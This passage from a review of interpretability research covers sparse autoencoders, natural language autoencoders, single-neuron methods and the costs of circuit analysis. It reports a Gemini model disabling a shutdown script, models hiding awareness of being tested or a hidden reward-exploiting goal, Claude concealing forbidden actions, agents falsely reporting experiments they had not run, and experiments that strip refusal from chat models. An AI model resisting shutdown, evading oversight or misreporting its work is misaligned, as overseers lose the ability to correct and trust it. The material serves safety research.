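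These dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated. OpenAI reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that most papers understated such losses. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the increase in prediction error on a linear scale, but an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further reduction takes more training. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, replied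 that he basically agreed. A study of circuits would also need SAEs at many layers, and their errors could add up.

### Which instruction-tuned models have dictionaries?

Outside researchers cannot use the sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-4 or Claude, so they depend on open suites. The first large suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, came out in 2024, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

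| Suite | Models and layers | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B at every layer, 27B at a few | 9B only, at three layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B at every layer | none |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, Llama 3.3 70B at layer 50 | both |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at every layer, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | all sizes |

Until Gemma Scope 2, researchers who wanted to study refusal at any layer they chose had to apply a dictionary trained on a base model to a chat model, and they risked missing features that matter for safety. Several of the experiments below have this weakness.

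### Tests against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this work solved basic problems, such as showing that nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs to the largest models. The team had judged progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. It now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful.

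In March 2025 the team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on jailbreaks unlike anything in its training data. A classifier using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The researchers had expected the SAE classifier to handle unfamiliar requests better than the probe, because a classifier built from a few interpretable features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

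SAEs also scored poorly on an earlier benchmark, AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford released in January 2025. It covers 500 concepts and uses the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One half tests whether a method can detect a concept in text. A simple method, which uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. SAE features scored about 0.70. The other half tests whether a method can get the model to include the concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2, and an answer scores well only if it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. Prompting averaged about 0.89 and SAE features about 0.17. The difference in averages did little better than SAEs, at about 0.24, so this half of the benchmark shows the strength of prompting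 more than any special weakness of SAEs.

AxBench also chose its features by their automatic labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. But a feature that responds to a concept may do nothing to make the model produce it, as the two "green" features in the previous section showed. When Arad and colleagues later chose features by their effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. The poor result therefore came partly from how AxBench selected features.

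### A matched test on refusal

If a few features control refusal, switching them off should change the model's behaviour while barely disturbing the rest of its computation. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) tested this by trying to remove refusal from chat models. A higher score in these experiments means that the model gave more harmful answers, and so that the intervention controlled refusal better.

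They first computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused minus the average on those it answered. Ordinary steering pushes the residual stream against this direction. For the SAE method, they ranked the features by how closely their decoder vectors matched the direction and switched off between 50 and 3,200 of them. The SAE for their main model, Gemma 2 9B, has about 16,000 features at layer 20. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was coherent and an automatic judge, Llama Guard, rated it unsafe. A second judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, checked whether the answer did what the request asked.

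Using one method at the wrong strength can easily make the other look better, so Luo and colleagues compared them at equal total changes to the residual stream. At first the SAE did better. On Gemma 2 9B, the share of requests that got harmful answers was 7–10 percentage points higher with SAE features switched off than with steering. But steering acted on every layer and the SAE on only one, so for the same total change, steering altered each layer much less.

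The researchers then confined steering to layer 20 as well. They also tried a version restricted to combinations of the selected SAE features, which covered 68–84% of the refusal direction. The table shows how often each method produced a coherent harmful answer in 960 tests.

| Relative change to the residual stream | SAE features switched off | Steering at the same layer | Steering within the SAE's directions |
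|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The SAE method had lost its earlier advantage and now did worse. Only the smallest gap, between 13.5% and 14.2%, could easily be due to chance. HarmBench's judge gave lower scores, but the methods ranked in almost the same order. At the largest change, the SAE method also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 12 points more than same-layer steering did.

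The last column suggests that the dictionary did contain directions that control refusal, but that switching features off was a poor way to use them. This may be because switching off a feature only removes its current contribution, while steering can change the activations further in the same direction.

Luo and colleagues ran the corrected comparison only on Gemma 2 9B. On the other models, they compared the SAE with steering at every layer. Both result columns below give the SAE's score minus the steering score, in percentage points, over three strengths.

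| Model | Harmful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +6 to +17 | −44 to −50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +7 to +10 | −9 to +1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +30 to +38 | −6 to +3 |

On Gemma 2 2B, most of the apparent successes were not real. With 1,600 features switched off, Llama Guard classified 47.7% of the answers as successful attacks, but the HarmBench judge classified only 0.8% that way. The model was producing text that looked unsafe but would not help anyone do harm, and it had lost most of its ability to do arithmetic. The two judges roughly agreed about the steered answers from the same model and about the SAE answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Testing only the 2-billion-parameter model would have given a misleading picture of the larger ones.

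The SAE method's large advantage on Llama is less impressive than it looks. Luo and colleagues say their steering baseline was not too weak, because even at more than twice the SAE's strength it produced harmful answers only 5.7% of the time. Such a low rate seems like a reason to doubt the baseline, since other researchers have disabled refusal in a wide range of chat models by removing a single direction. On Gemma 2 27B, which the team ran in a compressed form, the SAE method reached 75% and steering at most 43%, but steering was again spread over all layers, and ordinary steering did better than the SAE method on the one model where the comparison was fair.

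The controls also suggest that sparsity does not make an SAE edit safe. Switching off 1,600 randomly chosen features in Gemma 2 9B cut its mathematics score from 70% to 38%, but lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, by only about one point. No single refusal feature raised the rate of harmful answers above 4%. Refusal in this model seems to depend on hundreds of features at once.

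The SAE may have performed poorly partly because some tests used features learned from base models, as neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope has a dictionary for the instruction-tuned 2B or Llama model. Repeating the experiment with Gemma Scope 2, and steering at only one layer in every test, would show how much this matters and allow a fairer comparison of model sizes.

### The case for SAEs

In all of these tests, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, such as harmful intent or refusal. Luo and colleagues even used the refusal direction to select the SAE features, and they say they did not test whether an SAE could have discovered that direction. Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are meant for discovery, and are hardly needed when researchers already have labelled examples of what they want to find.

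There is good evidence for this narrower claim. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery without labels. In the team's own failed experiment, SAE features also helped it notice accidental patterns in a low-quality dataset. In a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model without being told that its trainers had given it a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its scoring system. Three teams found the goal using several tools, including SAEs. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. This supports giving auditors access to a model's internals and training data, but it is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed.

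Work on SAEs has continued. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) described a version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation, and some attribution graphs still use SAE features as nodes. But researchers are less hopeful than they were that an SAE dictionary would be the natural starting point for almost any question about a model.

### DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

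In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and would concentrate on problems with a measurable link to safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. SAEs had a large, persistent approximation error. When researchers remove a component, other components can compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Important behaviour also increasingly involves long reasoning and tool use, which older methods handle poorly.

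The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero on the company's existing alignment tests. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it. This shows that a very simple technique can help with safety work on one of the largest models, although the 8% should be interpreted with some caution because the intervention itself could cause misbehaviour.

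DeepMind now recommends first trying the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't examine the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

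*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves GPT-2 small off its list of good places to begin an open-ended project, although its first author, Neel Nanda, wrote the library that made the model so convenient to study. According to the post, such models are so far from current ones that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. The post does not rule out good projects on GPT-2 small, but it calls for stronger evidence that the results matter.

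*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this approach will crowd out research that improves understanding but doesn't beat other methods on a given task. Interpretability now has to compete with methods that avoid the extra work of studying a model's internals. The DeepMind researchers accept that undirected research may sometimes produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field should do. But their experience with SAEs is a strong argument for testing usefulness early, since better reconstruction scores were such a poor guide to it.

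### Describing activations in words

An SAE's output still takes work to interpret. Someone has to look at the text that activates a feature and decide what the feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary language. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises

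$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where AR is the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important makes the vector harder to rebuild, so the verbaliser learns to include it. Because the description consists of separate words, the researchers cannot pass gradients back through it. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

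This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. The three NLAs differed in training as well as size, so the researchers do not treat these results as evidence about scaling.

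NLAs were first developed on large chat models and had no earlier version on GPT-2. GPT-2 small would be a poor place to develop them because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and GPT-2 small cannot follow an instruction to describe anything. SAEs went from small models to large ones over about a year, but methods that depend on a capable model have to start on one, so they have no GPT-2 version to transfer from.

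Several checks suggest that the descriptions reflect something real:

- **A change of language.** Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, as though the model had guessed that the user was not a native speaker. The researchers went looking for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.
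- **A change of rhyme.** In a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.
- **A search for hidden codes.** The two models might have developed a private code that only looked like English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

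For safety, the most important use is detecting when a model suspects a test but does not say so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The model declined without mentioning any suspicion, while the NLA described the scenario as one "designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so the researchers varied things that should affect its suspicion. The NLA detected awareness of testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the scenarios more realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

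The main drawback of NLAs is that they produce false claims at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several positions in the text is more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which can be checked against it. Claims about the model's internal state matter more and are much harder to verify. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a similar objection and adds that an NLA gives no way to trace a statement to the part of the activation that led to it.

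Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. When Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491, the NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. They also gave NLAs to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with the model from the 2025 auditing exercise. Even without access to the training data, these agents did better than agents with other tools. The team has released NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can check how often the descriptions mislead.

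### Back to single neurons

Other researchers question whether interpretability needed dictionaries in the first place. In November 2026 the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and results from an image model are weak evidence about chat systems.

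Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a language model. They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses only a small part of its network for each token, and again began at this size instead of working up from a small model. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, so most of the work seems to depend on a small number of strong activations.
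- Most neurons had either one role or one role that was far more important than the rest.
- AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. With only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage or whether the passage was random text.

The last comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the Goodfire team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair. Bushnaq's criticism of SAEs also applies to the first result, because a 2.9% increase in prediction error can be a larger loss of ability than it appears.

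Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provide separate support from open models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To find out what a neuron contributes, they use the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a change at a middle layer would affect the model's output. The lens averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and a newer version discards the positions that give noisy readings (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing at most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

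For detection, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search pick neurons whose descriptions matched the kind of text they wanted to find. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, without any labelled examples. Trained classifiers usually do better when labelled examples are available, so neurons, like SAE features, are mainly useful when there are none. Unlike SAE features, neurons come with the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary or worry about what it missed. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models after unlearning.

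A few weeks of results on open models are not enough to show whether single neurons will replace SAEs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. A direct comparison of neurons and SAE features on the same model and safety task, with controls like those Luo and colleagues used, would be more informative than the best examples of either method.

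### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic described a change similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

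Lindsey's reasons come from problems with the newest models. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems and have tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time, but its written reasoning may no longer reveal this. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind could explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour by reading what the model wrote. If that stops working, investigators will need tools that read activations directly and will have to show that those tools work on the models involved.

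## What does mechanistic analysis cost as models grow?

Most of the methods covered so far run on large models, but some become far more expensive than they are on GPT-2 small. Researchers pay to run interventions on a model, store its activations, train dictionaries and interpret the results, and these four costs grow at very different rates. An exhaustive circuit search that takes a minute on GPT-2 small would take more than a year on a model with 70 billion parameters, while labelling a feature costs about the same for any model.

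### Testing every connection

The most thorough way to look for a circuit is to patch every connection in the model, one at a time. The number of connections depends on the architecture. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each with $H$ attention heads and one MLP block. If every head and every MLP block counts as a node, along with the model's input and output, the number of nodes is

$$N = L(H+1) + 2$$

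Because every component can read the output of all earlier ones from the residual stream, every pair of nodes has a connection, except for two heads in the same layer, which work side by side. The number of connections is

$$E = \frac{N(N-1)}{2} - L\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

For GPT-2 small, this gives 158 nodes and 11,611 connections. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) report the same counts for the graph from which they cut 12 connections to make the model less toxic.

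Each run also takes more computation on a larger model, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the total computation rises faster than the number of connections. The times in the table are rough estimates for 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. They assume two operations per parameter per token and a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Model | Nodes | Connections | Cost of testing each once, relative to GPT-2 small | Time |
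|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 158 | 11,611 | 1 | 1 minute |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,058 | 543,281 | about 3,000 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5,202 | 13,366,521 | about 650,000 | 14 months |

Dividing the model more finely increases these counts further. The Edge Pruning study treated each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which roughly tripled its count to 3.87 million connections in a 13-billion-parameter model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if every MLP neuron at every token position is a node, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

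In their study of Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of this computation by patching only the 45 components with the largest direct effects. This method misses components that affect the output mainly through later components, so a full search needs another way to reduce the computation.

### Replacing the runs with a gradient

*Attribution patching* estimates the result of every patch without carrying it out. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the altered prompt, and $M$ a score for the model's output, such as the gap between two logits. The estimate is

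$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial M / \partial a$ measures how quickly the score changes when the activation changes slightly. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $a$ and $a'$ for every component. One backward pass, which training also uses, gives all the gradients. *SAGE* (2024) explains that these three passes also cover every connection in the graph.

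A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole estimate takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per pair of prompts. The number of connections no longer matters much. Chinchilla requires about 565 times as much computation as GPT-2 small, instead of 650,000 times.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activations, and it can be badly wrong when this is false. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways it can miss an important component. One occurs when attention is already close to 100%. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words and gives one of them 99.75%, because that word's score is 6 points higher. At this level, a small change in the score barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. If a patch lowers the score by 12 points, the attention falls to 0.25%, but the gradient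 predicts a fall of only about 3 percentage points.

The other problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component might raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true total of 0.10. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero and the component appears unimportant.

Kramár and colleagues correct for the attention problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. They then patch the top-ranked components individually to find false positives, and patch random groups of the remaining ones to estimate how large a missed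 effect could be. In tests on Pythia base models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and the corrections improved it further.

Individual estimates can still be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of connections and found only a weak match (an R² of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. But the method beat an earlier automated search at recovering known circuits, which suggests it can be good enough for choosing components even when its estimates are inaccurate.

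### Does the approximation get worse with size?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of it comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the nonlinearity of the patched component itself is a poor guide to it. Their correction adds a second term to the estimate:

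$$\hat{\Delta} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf{T}} H \delta$$

Here $\delta = a' - a$, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. One more backward pass gives $H\delta$ without building the whole matrix. For large changes, the method splits the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and corrects each one.

The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first.

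| Task | Model | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| indirect objects | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| later year | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| later year | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| recalling facts | Pythia 410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| recalling facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| recalling facts | Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

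On these tasks, the error depends more on the task than on model size, and it does not grow consistently with size. The correction works well on the indirect-object task in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but it barely helps with factual recall in any of the models. A researcher who checked attribution patching only on the indirect-object task would trust it too much for questions about what a model knows. Part of the difference may come from the altered prompts, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect-object task and inserted random tokens in the other two.

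The correction offsets some of the savings because it needs separate passes for each head. On the two largest models, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate that *integrated gradients*, an older method that averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, would take about 25 GPU-days. The real gap is probably smaller, since by the paper's count five correction steps need as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten points, and the researchers ran the five-step version on Llama 3.1 8B.

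They also propose correcting only the estimates whose second term is large compared with the first. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In one case, attribution patching ranked a head 27th when its true rank was 7th. The head's second term was large enough to trigger the correction, which moved it up to 12th.

Gradient methods have therefore made a first search practical on models with around 8 billion parameters, but checking a complete circuit takes many more runs. The Pythia comparison described earlier used gradients and still left out the two largest models for lack of computing power.

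### Storing activations

Probes and steering vectors need little storage. A thousand activation vectors from Llama 3 8B, each with 4,096 entries of 16 bits, take up about 8 megabytes. Training an SAE takes billions of vectors. For one billion tokens, the residual stream at a single layer takes up

$$10^9 \times 768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.5 \text{ TB}$$

in GPT-2 small, and

$$10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 8.2 \text{ TB}$$

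in Llama 3 8B. Saving every layer would take about 18 TB for GPT-2 small and 262 TB for Llama 3 8B. That is 14 times as much for a model with 65 times as many parameters. Storage grows more slowly than the model because it depends on the width of the residual stream, while the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width.

Activations still take up a lot of storage. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that a token takes up 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 as an activation vector. Instead of saving activations for later, its system runs the language model until a buffer is full, trains the SAE on the buffer's contents in random order, and refills the buffer when half of them have been used.

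For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues instead stored the activations because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same ones. At 32 bits per entry, activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB, and the project saved about 20 PiB (roughly 22,500 TB) in total. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Training a single SAE required reading more than 1 GiB per second, so the team built servers that let several training runs share each read.

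McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of activations for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope. If disk space costs $20 per terabyte per month, storing one layer's activations from Llama 3 8B for a billion tokens costs about $160 a month, while storing the original Gemma Scope's activations costs about $450,000 a month. Storage is therefore a major cost when a study covers a whole model rather than one layer.

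### Training dictionaries

An SAE with $M$ features for activation vectors of width $d$ has about $2dM$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. An SAE with 25,000 features for GPT-2 small has about 38 million parameters. One of Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 features and a width of 3,584, has about 940 million, more than seven times as many as GPT-2 small itself.

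Training a single SAE of this size is still manageable. Lieberum and colleagues report that training on a batch of 4,096 activation vectors took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older type of Google processor. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, excluding the time to generate the activations. The academic paper *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports a training time of about 24 hours for each of its language-model SAEs, on one A100 GPU.

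Gemma Scope took a lot of computing power because it involved training hundreds of dictionaries. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Gemma Scope covers three locations in each, so one dictionary per location takes 126 training runs. The team trained more to vary the number of features and how many could be active at once. In total, according to Google DeepMind (2024), the project used more than 20% as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 15% as much as was used to train Gemma 2 9B.

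Dictionaries that span several layers are harder to scale. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and every later one, so the transcoder needs $L(L+1)/2$ blocks of decoder weights for a model with $L$ layers. That is 78 blocks for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 528 for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, and 3,240 for a model with 80 layers.

McDougall and colleagues used specialised code that skips inactive features, which made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they had to spread the weights over many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they provide a dictionary that covers four layers and needs fewer resources. The suite therefore supports full cross-layer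 graphs only for models well below 7 billion parameters.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

Gemma Scope 2 sped up SAE training for each instruction-tuned model by starting with the finished SAE from the base version and continuing training on chat responses. This also made training more stable and makes the two SAEs easier to compare. The speedup depends on the two models representing many things in the same way, which earlier tests found was usually but not always the case.

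The team also built multi-layer dictionaries by combining single-layer ones. Simply joining them produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and skipped features that closely resembled those already chosen. The features in one such dictionary stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, which suggests that the single-layer versions were a good approximation.

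Starting a large model's dictionary from a small model's is less straightforward, because a GPT-2 small feature is a vector of 768 entries and doesn't fit into a residual stream of 4,096. Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map between the residual streams of two models, and reported that a dictionary carried over with this map could reduce the compute needed for training on the larger model by about 50%. The method reduces the compute needed to find features that the two models share, but it helps less with features that only the larger model has, such as those that instruction tuning may add.

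### Labelling features automatically

A finished dictionary contains thousands or millions of unnamed features. To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate it and ask for a description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) calculates the cost per feature from the number of tokens the language model reads (its instructions and the example passages), the number it writes, and the price of each. The calculation doesn't include the size of the model under study. With this paper's method, describing every feature in a set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost about $65 using GPT-4o-mini, or $1,088 using the larger GPT-4o.

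Checking feature descriptions used to be the expensive part, because a language model had to read each description and predict the feature's activation on every token of a passage. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI tested a simpler check, in which the model only identifies which passages contain the feature. Judging five passages took about 780 input tokens instead of 24,000. The group estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an even cheaper check, which compares numerical representations of the text and costs about $50 per 100,000 features.

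At EleutherAI's rates, labelling all of the roughly 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $26,000 to $170,000. That is a significant expense for a university laboratory, but few projects need labels for every feature, and labelling a single dictionary costs very little.

The quality of the explanations may not carry over to larger models as well as the price does. EleutherAI's explanations scored lower for Llama 3 8B than for GPT-2. EleutherAI suggests this could be because the Llama dictionaries were smaller relative to the model, or because the features needed more complex explanations. A large share of the explanations also failed a stricter test, in which a model had to use the explanation to write new text that would activate the feature.

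### Human time and AI agents

After labelling a model's features, researchers still have to explain how the model used them. When Anthropic announced its attribution graphs in March 2025, it said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. If each graph takes three hours and about one in four gives a satisfying explanation, each successful explanation takes about 12 hours of work. Today's chat models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so studying their behaviour this way by hand would be impractical.

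Researchers now give some of this work to AI agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that finds and explains features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, one agent compares activations on Spanish and other text and picks out candidates. Another proposes a description, writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the description when the results don't fit. Each revision requires new passages and new runs of the model, so the process takes more computation than writing a label in one step.

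It is less clear how much the extra work improves the descriptions. A revised description scored higher than the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, one of them would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one feature's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

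Agents can also run whole interpretability experiments. For now, they save time on interpretation but add the work of checking their reports. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that reported removing components and measuring the effect when their code had not done so. The speaker's own system reruns experiments and tests whether the findings extend to new cases, but it also uses agents, and there is no established way to evaluate them.

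### What academic groups can afford

The weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the model fits on a single research GPU with room for gradients on short prompts. A university group can use it to make steering vectors, train probes, run attribution patching and train an SAE for one layer. Limited computing power is now a weak reason to do any of these only on GPT-2 small. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take up about 140 GB at the same precision, so even simple experiments need several large GPUs.

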